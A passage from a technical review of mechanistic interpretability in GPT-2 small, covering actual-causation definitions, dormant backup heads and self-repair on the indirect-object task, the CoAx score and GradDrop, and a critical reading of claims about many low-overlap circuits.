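| A | Yes | No | Part of a cause | Cause |
| B | Yes | No | Part of a cause | Not a cause |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Cause | Not a cause, since A is enough |

Halpern's definition therefore favours both routes together in the saturating model and route A in the standby model. Neither faithfulness nor completeness distinguishes between these two cases.

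The calculation for A in the standby model is the same as the one for its direct effect. A component is a cause by this definition if removing its direct effect is enough to change the outcome. An early head with no direct effect can also be a cause, because condition 2 lets later components respond. Checking the condition is hard in general because it may require searching over many sets of components to hold fixed. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete even for a single factor, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

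### Disputes over the definition

Halpern knows of no way to prove that any definition of actual causation is the right one. The two earlier versions, by Halpern and Pearl, allow us to silence B while testing A, so they count each route in the saturating model as a full cause. So does a test from legal theory, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that this test never defines "sufficient" and has difficulty with the Suzy and Billy example. Faithfulness has a similar problem, because it treats B as sufficient in the standby model, although B would have been sufficient only if A had been silenced.

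The verdict also depends on which variables we include. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, and preemption looks like overdetermination. A researcher who records only the ablations and the final margin can't distinguish the two either. Extra variables can also turn parts of a cause into full causes. In Halpern's example, lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough to start a forest fire. Adding variables for whether the fire came from one of them or from both makes each a cause. Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what we want to know. For circuits, the verdict can therefore depend on whether we study heads, neurons or whole layers.

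The definition also has known counterexamples. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses an election in which the definition counts every vote as a cause, although Halpern agrees that only two should count. Researchers still use the definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies it to neural network predictions, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on it while listing several newer alternatives.

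The objection that matters most for ablation concerns unequal contributions. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. By Halpern's definition, Jane is not a cause of his death. But if Julie's only options were half a dose or a whole one, Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what else Julie could have done.

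The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose that in the saturating model A writes 3 and B writes 1.5, with the cap still at 3. Setting A to zero lowers the margin to 1.5, so A is a cause and B is not. If the researcher instead uses mean ablation, and this happens to leave A at 1.5, ablating A alone no longer lowers the margin. Ablating A and setting B to zero does lower it, so B becomes part of a cause even though the intact model is the same and only the replacement value has changed.

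Dyrkolbotn would count a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. By that standard, B contributes in this model under either ablation, because it writes 1.5 and nothing blocks it. In the standby model, B writes nothing in the intact run, which is the evidence that A blocked it.

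## Finding dormant backups by removing the primary heads first

To find a component that works only when another is missing, an analyst can remove the other one and search again. Wang and colleagues did this by hand when they knocked out the three name movers of GPT-2 small and repeated their path patching. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced CoAx, a score that a program can compute for every head. The analyst supplies a set of primary heads, and the score measures how much each remaining head's ablation effect grows once that set is ablated.

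### Scoring the growth

Let S be the primary set and u a candidate head. Let z_0 be the intact model's logits for the whole vocabulary, and let z_u, z_S and z_(S+u) be the logits after ablating u, S or both. The head's effect before and after the removal of S is

δ_u = z_0 − z_u

δ_(u|S) = z_S − z_(S+u)

Each effect is a list of about 50,000 changes, one per token. Gong and colleagues reduce it to one number by taking the variance of the changes, with each token t weighted by the probability p_t that the intact model gives it:

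E(δ) = Σ_t p_t · (δ_t − m)², where m = Σ_t p_t · δ_t

They average this over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the variance ignores such a shift. The weights ensure that changes to very unlikely tokens count for little. The score is then

CoAx(u) = E(δ_(u|S)) − E(δ_u).

A dormant backup scores high because its effect is small with the primary heads in place and large once they are removed. A head scores zero if it has no effect in either state or the same effect in both. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer or any gradients. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 283 passes over the prompts, which run in seconds on one graphics processor.

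### Interaction terms

The interaction between two heads is the part of their joint ablation effect that their separate effects don't explain:

I(A, B) = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

In the earlier two-head model, head A contributes 2.0 to the margin, head B contributes 0.5 (or 1.7 when A is removed), and the rest of the model contributes 1.0.

| Heads removed | Margin | Fall from 3.5 |
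|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0 |
| A | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The interaction is 2.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.2, which is how much more B contributes when A is missing. Removing B has an effect of 0.5 while A is present and 1.7 after A is removed, a difference of 1.2.

Suppose we apply the score to the margin alone, replacing the variance with the square of one number. Head B then scores 1.7² − 0.5² = 2.64. A third head whose removal lowers the margin by 2.0 both before and after A is removed scores zero. Ranking heads only by their effect after A is removed would put this third head first, since its effect of 2.0 is larger than B's 1.7.

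Squaring also has the drawback of somewhat favouring heads that already mattered. A head whose effect grows from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 1.29, while one whose effect grows from 0 to 1.0 scores only 1.00.

With three primary heads, a candidate can interact with each one, with each pair, and with all three together, which makes seven terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect equals the sum of these terms. Two measurements for each candidate give this sum, although terms of opposite sign can cancel. Estimating only the three terms that involve a single primary head takes 567 passes and recovers the known backups almost as well, so on IOI most of the signal seems to come from interactions between the candidate and one primary head.

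### Why measurements on single heads can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements on the intact model can't identify a dormant backup, however precise they are. The proof is a small constructed model. Let q be 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone. A backup b and an irrelevant head n both have an activation of 1, and ablation sets it to 0. The logits are

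z = z_base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w,

where w is some fixed change to the logits. Head n does not appear in the formula at all.

When q is 1, the expression in brackets is 1 regardless of b's value. Neither ablating b nor changing it slightly has any effect, so its ablation effect and gradient are both zero. The same is true of n. The two heads also have the same activation, so any score computed only from activation, ablation effect and gradient is the same for both. When q drops to 0, the expression in brackets equals b, so ablating b removes w from the logits, while ablating n still changes nothing.

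This is an OR gate. The result covers only a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect. It doesn't cover the head's weights, the tokens it attends to, whether it tends to be active together with the primary heads, or measurements on pairs of heads. In the formula, the gradient for b depends on q, so a method that measures how one head's gradient changes with another head's output could detect this dependence without removing any heads. The proof also assumes that the backup is perfectly dormant, whereas the IOI backups contribute a little in the intact model.

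### Recovering the eight known backups

For the main test, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and checked whether the score ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. They used zero ablation and 96 prompts from one IOI template, with four different draws of prompts.

They report the result as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

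| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect of the single head | Intact | 0.603 |
| GradDrop, a gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect of the single head | Primaries removed | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Ratio of the two effects instead of the difference | Both | 0.984 |
| Activity that varies together with the name movers' | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the recipient's name | Intact | 0.96 |

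There are 1,064 possible pairs of a backup head and another head. A score of 0.941 means that about 63 of these pairs are in the wrong order, and a score of 0.665 means that about 356 are.

Among scores that estimate a single head's importance in the intact model, the best result is 0.665. The measures in the last two rows also come from the intact model and do about as well as CoAx. Using attention to the name requires knowing in advance what the backups should attend to, but using joint activity does not. The IOI backups are therefore hard to find by their importance in the intact model, but can be found with other measurements of it.

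ROC-AUC can also be misleadingly high when there are few correct answers. Only four of the eight backups are among the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores, and six are among the top twenty. Ranking heads by the ratio instead puts all eight in the top twenty, perhaps because the ratio does not favour heads whose effect was already large. Gong and colleagues keep the difference as their default because the proof about interactions applies to it directly and because the ratio is unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

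The heads identified by this ratio include 9.0 and 9.7, which are too early in the model for their output to change when the name movers are removed. Ablating these two heads can still have a larger effect once the name movers are gone, because later components may then respond differently.

This test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and measuring direct effects, which favors methods that remove the same heads. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is close to the original procedure, gives 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the recipient's name and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers. They excluded these and any heads that contributed nearly as much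 as the weakest of them, which left five heads on the dormant list.

CoAx scored 0.983 against this list, compared with 0.444 for single-head ablation. Three of the five heads are documented backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. As a group, the five responded more strongly to the loss of the name movers than similar heads in the same layers did, so the original list of eight is probably incomplete.

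### Removing the wrong heads

To test whether any large disturbance would make late heads more important, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets first instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC for the known backups fell to 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. Removing the induction heads gave 0.36. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.69, although it damaged the margin more than four times as much as removing the name movers.

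The primary set doesn't have to be complete. One name mover gives 0.94, and two give 0.97. Including heads that don't belong is more harmful. Adding one such head to the three name movers lowers the result to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

Rescaling by the final normalisation, which Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair, could also make every remaining head look more important. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with every normalisation layer's divisor frozen at its value in the intact model, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Normalisation was therefore adding noise to the ranking, and most of the backups' growth does not depend on it. The ROC-AUC varied little with the type of ablation (0.974 for mean ablation and 0.961 for resampling).

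### How much the backups restore

On these prompts, removing the name movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. The heads' direct contributions change far more:

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

(The columns do not add up to the margin because other parts of the model contribute too.)

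The backups roughly triple their contribution but supply slightly less than half of what the remaining heads recover. Gong and colleagues don't break down the rest, but much of it probably comes from weaker suppression by the two negative name movers, which are in the group of 133.

The backups also seem to respond gradually. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in four equal steps and measured the cost of ablating a backup at each point:

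| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average cost of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

This is almost a perfectly straight line, which fits the proportional responses that Ahmad and colleagues found. "Dormant" is therefore a slightly misleading word for these heads, because they already do a little and then do steadily more.

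### The freezing test

A head can contribute more after an ablation without being needed, since other heads might have filled the gap anyway. Gong and colleagues checked this by preventing the chosen heads from responding:

1. Run the intact model and save the chosen heads' outputs at the last position.
2. Remove the primary heads and record the margin.
3. Remove the primary heads again, but hold the chosen heads at their saved outputs.

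The further fall in the margin measures how much the chosen heads' response to the damage adds to it. Freezing is milder than ablation because a frozen head keeps its contribution from the intact model and loses only its response to the damage.

With the eight documented backups frozen, the margin fell to about 1.7 instead of 2.29. This difference of 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 increase in their direct contribution. Other components apparently made up for part of the loss, so self-repair also affects the test designed to measure it. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't respond to the loss of the name movers, so the whole 0.57 must come from the other six.

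Freezing the eight heads with the highest CoAx scores caused a drop of 0.90, while freezing random sets of eight caused an average drop of 0.27, with a wide spread. But a large drop doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups, because freezing the top eight heads according to GradDrop, which include none of the documented backups, caused a drop of 1.36. Freezing the eight heads whose activity best matched that of the name movers caused a drop of 1.97.

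Suppression is a likely explanation. A negative head frozen at its intact output keeps suppressing the correct name at full strength after the name movers have been removed, which lowers the margin just as freezing a backup does. Head 10.7, a negative head, is often in the top eight when heads are ranked by the change in their direct contribution, and freezing that top eight lowered the margin by 1.62. The test therefore detects self-repair in general, including self-repair that doesn't involve backup heads.

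### Completing the circuit

If the selected heads are the ones missing from an incomplete circuit, adding them should make the circuit respond to damage as the full model does. Gong and colleagues measured how far the margin falls when the name movers are removed from the full model and from the circuit alone. They defined incompleteness as the difference between the two falls.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
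|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the eight documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight heads by CoAx | 0.24 |
| With the eight heads that have the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

Adding the CoAx heads halves the gap. But the gap is even smaller in the last row, where only one of the eight heads is a documented backup, so a small gap doesn't show that the right heads were added. The measurement also covers only the subset made up of the three name movers, one of many in Wang and colleagues' completeness test.

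For a stricter comparison, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers together with eight selected heads and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by 0.99 on average for the CoAx heads and by 1.24 for random heads. A difference of 0.99 is large, since removing the name movers and all the documented backups lowers the margin by only 1.30, though Gong and colleagues describe the CoAx set as a close match. The CoAx heads look better on the whole output distribution, where their distance from the documented knockout is about a third of that for random heads.

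### Other mechanisms and other models

Only the eight IOI backups have established labels, so Gong and colleagues used the freezing test as the standard for other cases. They took four primary sets (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads) with three forms of prompt each, giving twelve instances. For each instance, they ranked the remaining heads by CoAx and by how much freezing them reduced performance, using separate prompts for the two rankings.

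The rankings agreed more than chance would predict in eleven of the twelve instances, but only weakly. The mean rank correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate token heads. This suggests that the score carries some information about self-repair, but not enough to reliably find the heads that repair an arbitrary circuit.

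The last experiment tests eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens, where induction heads help predict the second copy. Gong and colleagues removed each model's four main induction heads plus ten heads chosen by CoAx, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four heads plus ten random ones. Across the eight models, removing the set with the CoAx heads did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage.

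However, scores computed on the intact model did about as well here. Averaged across model families, the factor was 6.70 for CoAx and 6.86 for GradDrop. In three of the eight models, choosing the heads with the largest individual ablation effects also did more damage than CoAx. The experiment measures the damage from ablating the selected heads, and Gong and colleagues themselves warn in their discussion of IOI that damage does not identify a backup. The results show that CoAx selects important heads in larger models, but they are poor evidence that those heads are dormant backups.

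CoAx also requires the analyst to supply the primary set of heads. When repair is nearly complete, as it is on IOI, the analyst would first need to find those heads by their direct effects.

### Backups and suppressors both produce interactions

A program might get around this by using interaction terms to look for groups of heads whose joint removal does more damage than the sum of their separate removals. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) measured these terms for the documented groups of IOI heads in GPT-2 small. On the original template with mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.463, removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both lowered it by 1.869. The interaction is about 1.06, more than the two separate effects combined.

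But the name movers interact even more strongly with the negative heads. The second row below averages over eight forms of prompt, and a negative number means that the removal raised the margin:

| Group removed | Fall in margin, name movers present | Fall in margin, name movers gone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backups | 0.35 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Two negative heads | −2.27 | −0.44 | 1.83 |

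The second row is a result of copy suppression, which weakens without the name movers. Both interactions are positive, so a search for large positive interactions with the name movers would list the negative heads ahead of the backups. However, removing the name movers makes the backups' effects larger and the negative heads' effects smaller. CoAx compares the sizes of effects, so it should rank the negative heads low, which is a good argument for using growth instead of the interaction alone.

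Erramilli also tested how well these terms predict the effect of removing arbitrary subsets of the three groups. Adding up the separate group effects gave an average error of 0.386 logits. Including the interaction between name movers and backups reduced the error only to 0.377, while including the one between name movers and negative heads reduced it to 0.259. The backup interaction is large when both groups are removed completely, but few of the subsets came close to that. A researcher who ablates heads at random would therefore rarely notice the backups, even if their model predicted typical results accurately.

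These experiments start from groups of heads that earlier work identified. Erramilli points out that the method measures relations between the groups and does not discover the groups themselves.

### Gradient methods that allow for self-repair

Ablating every component separately is too slow for large models. In Chinchilla 70B, a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the result responds to a small change in that output. For a pair of prompts, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

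Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that self-repair can make the gradient-based estimate of a head's total effect badly wrong. Suppose that ablating a head has a direct effect of −2.0 and that later layers restore 1.9, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restored part by just 5%, giving 1.995, the estimated total is −0.005, one-twentieth of the true total.

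Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. This is equivalent to holding the layer at its normal output, so it cannot repair anything. If one layer is responsible for the 1.9 in the example, blocking it gives an estimate of −2.0, and the head stands out again. GradDrop averages the absolute values of all the estimates, so the others can't cancel the large one. In two of the three worst misses it corrected, the component's direct effect was 5 and 12 times its total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. In the third, the component had no direct effect, so something else must have cancelled.

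GradDrop therefore helps find primary components whose importance self-repair hides. It is much less useful for finding dormant backups, because it never removes the primary heads and a backup's gradient stays small in the intact model. This probably explains its score of 0.665 on the IOI backups. When Gong and colleagues computed GradDrop before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, the score rose to 0.938, almost the same as CoAx. Comparing the two states appears to matter more than the method of estimating effects, and a gradient version could need much less compute in a large model.

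Three other papers address related problems:

- *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass itself to allow for interactions between components.
- *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) uses joint ablations to expose redundancy between layers that separate ablations hide.
- *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time already mixes in interaction effects when the component's role depends on others.

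### Reading name copying from the weights

A head's weights are the same whether or not it is active, so they might reveal a backup without any ablation. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) describes MAPS, a method that does this without running the model. For each head, MAPS multiplies the model's input vectors for tokens, the head's output weights, and the vectors the model uses to score tokens. The result is a table with one row and one column per token. Each entry estimates how strongly the head would raise the score of one token if it attended to another.

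MAPS tests for name copying by checking how often the highest entry in a name's row is that same name. A head counts as a name copier if this happens for at least 15% of the names. A version with the signs reversed detects heads that suppress names.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three name movers and both negative heads. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, six of which are among the eight documented backups. Elhelo and Geva describe one of the two backups it missed as a backup for the negative heads. This may be head 9.7, since the appendix by Wang and colleagues describes 9.7 as writing negatively.

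Six out of eight is a good result for a method that uses no prompts, but the other 15 heads are not known backups. The weights show what a head would copy if it attended to a name, but not whether it does attend to one. Head 8.11, for example, copies 88% of names according to its weights. When run, it copied 23% of them after "This is a document about" and 92% in a prompt made up of copying examples. Some of the 15 may act as backups on other tasks or on untested IOI prompts.

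MAPS could first narrow the candidates from 141 heads to about 20, and removing the name movers would then show which of those heads respond. But this only works for functions that can be written as pairs of tokens, such as a name and its copy. Duplicate token heads and S-inhibition heads pass on information about repetition and position, which can't be written that way, so finding their backups still depends on ablation.

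## Twenty low-overlap circuits for one task in GPT-2 small

CoAx looks for single heads that matter more after other heads are removed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and colleagues look for whole circuits. They find one circuit that performs a task, then search again with a penalty on every connection the first one uses. In GPT-2 small, this produced two IOI circuits that pick the right name on every prompt and overlap by only 4.1%. They conclude that a task has no single mechanism. They also argue that backups can't explain the result, because the intact model already uses all of these circuits. Their experiments support this second claim much less than the first.

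### Learning which connections to keep

The search extends DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. They call part of a model a "sheaf" if it still performs a task when everything outside it is set to zero. Most earlier circuit tests used mean or resample ablation instead.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Most lead into attention heads, because each head has three separate inputs. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies.

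Nobody can try every combination of 32,491 on-off switches. DiscoGP therefore gives each connection e an adjustable number l_e and computes

s_e = sigmoid((l_e + noise) / temperature),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The connection stays if s_e is above 0.5. To compute gradients, the method treats this on-off decision as if it were the smooth value s_e. Training changes only the numbers l_e, never the model's own weights, and it minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

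L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparsity + λ_o · L_overlap

- **Fidelity** is large if the sheaf gives a low probability to the answer that the full model prefers.
- **Completeness** is large if the rest of the model, without the sheaf, does anything other than split its probability evenly between the possible answers.
- **Sparsity** adds up sigmoid(l_e) over all connections and divides by their number.
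- **Overlap** is the same sum, but only over connections that an earlier sheaf already uses.

Xi Chen and colleagues added the last term, which raises the penalty for reusing a connection from λ_s to λ_s + λ_o. This discourages reuse but doesn't forbid it, so a connection that still reappears was probably hard for the search to replace.

### Two IOI sheaves with 96 connections in common

The two main IOI sheaves have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's connections. They share 96 of the 2,351 that belong to either, an overlap of 4.1%. Both give the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's on all test prompts, though Xi Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that the full model gets right.

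They repeated the search on other tasks, most of them from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In another, the docstring task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name.

| Task | Accuracy of the two sheaves | Overlap with the penalty | Overlap without it | Overlap in components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
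| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 66.9% |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| Number of a reflexive pronoun | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Agreement of "this" or "these" with a noun (four versions) | 96.2% to 100% | 5.8% to 7.5% | 19.7% to 25.9% | 49.0% to 71.8% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

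(The accuracies and the component overlap are for the sheaves found with the penalty.)

The two IOI sheaves contain 68% and 73% of the model's components and, as the last column shows, share most of them. The sheaves differ mainly in how they connect these components. A researcher looking for the heads that perform IOI would get two long and fairly similar lists. But two random selections of these sizes would already overlap by 54%, so the observed 64.2% is not strong evidence of a common mechanism either.

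Accuracy is also a looser standard than Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, which compares margins. A sheaf that puts the right name only 0.01 logits above the wrong one gets the same accuracy score as one that matches the full model's usual lead of more than 3 logits.

### More overlap than chance

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the overlap of 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 connections, an overlap of 1.9%. The sheaves share 96, about twice as many. Random variation would typically change the count by only six or seven, so chance does not explain the excess, which remains even though the search tried to avoid shared connections.

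The pair is also an extreme one, apparently the pair with the lowest overlap that the search produced. Xi Chen and colleagues separately ran the IOI search twenty times with the penalty and twenty times without it, and they list the size of every sheaf. The chance figures below follow from those sizes:

| Sheaves compared | Connections in all of them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The main pair | 96 | 46 |
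| First two of the twenty runs without the penalty | 292 | 27 |
| First two of the twenty runs with the penalty | 213 | 27 |
| First three with the penalty | 105 | less than 1 |
| All twenty with the penalty | 11 | practically 0 |

The twenty penalised sheaves average 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they use 7,382 different connections, while twenty random sets of the same sizes would use about 14,300. The sheaves therefore draw on a limited part of the model and share connections far more than chance would predict.

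Random sets are a weak baseline, because any working sheaf needs a path from the input to the output, and some connections may be useful for almost any task. But the comparison does undermine one argument by Xi Chen and colleagues, who take the shrinking set of common connections as evidence that the searches don't converge on a core. That set can only stay the same size or shrink as they add runs, whether or not there is a core. The size at which it stops shrinking is what matters, and it stayed at 11 connections for the last five runs.

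Those 11 connections also reach more than 90% accuracy on their own, with everything else set to zero. Each of the twenty sheaves therefore contains the same small circuit plus, on average, more than 900 other connections that raise the accuracy by less than ten percentage points. An appendix to the paper similarly suggests that the common connections may be "essentially indispensable" and that the extra ones may partly be noise.

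### Why the model fails without one sheaf

A and B are the main pair of circuits. Removing A lowers the model's accuracy to 46.2%, and removing B lowers it to 45.8%, both slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. If the model could use either circuit, it should still perform the task without A, because removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, along with about 30,000 others.

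One possible explanation is that B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, in which case the two sheaves are not independent routes. Another is that the rest of the model interferes with B, which passed its own test only with everything else silenced. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not report two runs that would help distinguish these explanations: one testing B alone without the shared connections, and one removing A from the full model but keeping those connections.

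Xi Chen and colleagues searched the 11 connections common to the twenty-run set for the smallest subset that still worked, and found one with only three. When they removed these three from each of the twenty sheaves, average accuracy fell from 99.6% to 52.3%. Removing any one sheaf from the model also removes these three connections from the other nineteen, which is enough to explain why none of them can take over. This would also explain A and B if both contain the three connections, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether they do.

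The completeness term probably encourages this pattern, because it rewards a sheaf for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. If removing a few connections disables the whole model, a search can easily satisfy the term by including them, so separate searches will tend to pick the same ones. The near-chance scores are therefore partly a result of the search's training objective, and they are weak evidence about whether the model has alternatives.

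### Three connections through a negative head

The three-connection sheaf is a single chain from the input to the first MLP, then to the value input of an attention head, and then to the output. On its own, it gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right.

The head is number 7 in layer 10, counting layers from zero. If the paper also counts heads from zero, this is head 10.7, the stronger of the two negative name movers. Its place at the centre of an IOI circuit is strange, because it normally lowers the score of the correct name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* doesn't comment on this.

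A simple mechanism could explain how such a head solves the task alone. The sheaf has no connection into the head's query or key, which determine where it attends, so the head should give every earlier position the same weight. It then lowers the score of every word in the prompt, and lowers repeated words more. In the Mary and John prompt, John occurs twice and Mary once. If each mention lowers a name's score by one point, John ends up at −2 and Mary at −1, so Mary scores higher. The head would make errors when it suppresses one name much more strongly than the other. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, but it follows from what the head's weights do and from which inputs are missing.

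If it is right, the sheaf performs IOI by counting names, while the same head in the intact model responds to the name that earlier heads predict. The three connections are sufficient for the task, but running them alone changes what the head does.

### Whether the core is indispensable

Xi Chen and colleagues argue that even this core is not essential, and they give two kinds of evidence. First, they removed its connections from the otherwise intact model:

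| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Input to first MLP | 99.9% |
| First MLP to value input of head 10.7 | 99.9% |
| Head 10.7 to output | 99.8% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper reports that removing any single edge "within the three-edge sheaf" leaves performance essentially unchanged, but this holds only in the full model. When the three-edge chain runs alone, removing any edge leaves the output with no information about the names.

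The results for two connections are hard to understand. Cutting the link from head 10.7 to the output breaks the chain but leaves accuracy at 99.8%. Cutting the head's value input as well lowers accuracy to 31.6%, even though this second cut can matter only through what the head passes to the layer 10 MLP and to layer 11. Other researchers have removed both negative heads entirely and found that the margin rises. They used mean ablation instead of zero ablation, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But the paper offers no explanation, and someone should reproduce this table before anyone relies on it.

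An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance. After the removal, the model ranks the giver's name higher on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so it still distinguishes the names but usually ranks the wrong one higher.

Second, they barred DiscoGP from using the three connections. On the full IOI task, it found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. It succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names and searched each half separately. They take this to mean that the core looks essential only because IOI combines two tasks.

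The split changes the task, however. In one half, the recipient is always the first name in the prompt, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to". In the other, it is always the second. A sheaf can get every prompt in one half right by copying the name in a fixed position, without detecting that the other name occurs twice, so success on each half separately doesn't show that the model has another way to do what IOI was meant to test. The counting mechanism above works for either order, which may be why the search needs the core when both orders are present.

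### Whether the intact model uses each sheaf

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* contrasts its circuits with the backup name movers and the Hydra effect, where another part of the model takes over only after one fails. It states that its circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation". If this were true of two separate circuits, both would contribute before any ablation, as in the saturating model with two parallel routes.

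The claim is interesting only if it means that each sheaf computes the answer in the intact model, since every connection in a transformer carries some signal on every prompt. The main test can't show this because it sets about 96% of the connections to zero, which can activate dormant routes and changes what almost every component in the sheaf receives. Researchers would need to compare what the sheaf's components write in the intact run with what they write when the sheaf runs alone, and the paper reports no such comparison.

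Both sheaves could also be active without being separate mechanisms. Suppose ten connections each add 0.4 to the margin, for a total of 4.0, and any five of them alone give a margin of 2.0 and the right answer on every prompt. The intact model adds up all ten contributions, so the first five and the last five are two halves of one sum, even though they look like two perfect circuits with no overlap. A test that required the full margin of 4.0 would reject both halves.

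*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP paper, defends zero ablation, arguing that the usual replacement values let too much information through. On IOI, the signal on an average connection had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with its mean-ablated replacement and 0.996 with its value on a corrupted prompt, where 1 means the same direction. A circuit that ACDC found by patching scored 51.6% with everything else set to zero, which is no better than guessing.

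They are right that a circuit that works only with outside help isn't self-contained. But similar signals need not carry similar information about the names. A large part of each signal may be the same on every prompt, and even an unrelated sentence gave a similarity of 0.597. The choice of ablation can also matter a great deal for neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

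The search may also create part of what it finds, because it adjusts tens of thousands of switches until the circuit performs the task. As a control for a similar method, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) applies the same pruning to networks with random weights, to check that the circuits are not just a by-product of the search. If DiscoGP could find accurate IOI sheaves in an untrained GPT-2, finding them in the trained one would be weak evidence of how that model does the task. Xi Chen and colleagues report no such control. Their results therefore show that many low-overlap sets of connections are sufficient for IOI, but not that the intact model uses each of them.

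### The existence theorem

Xi Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. The idea is that a model has so many possible subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same output. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. Assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt, regardless of which other connections are present. A circuit's effect is then a sum of lists of D numbers, where D is the number of prompts times the number of logits.
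2. Round every number in the sum to the nearest multiple of a small step δ. If a circuit has k connections and none contributes more than B to any logit, there are at most K = (⌈2kB/δ⌉ + 1)^D possible results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
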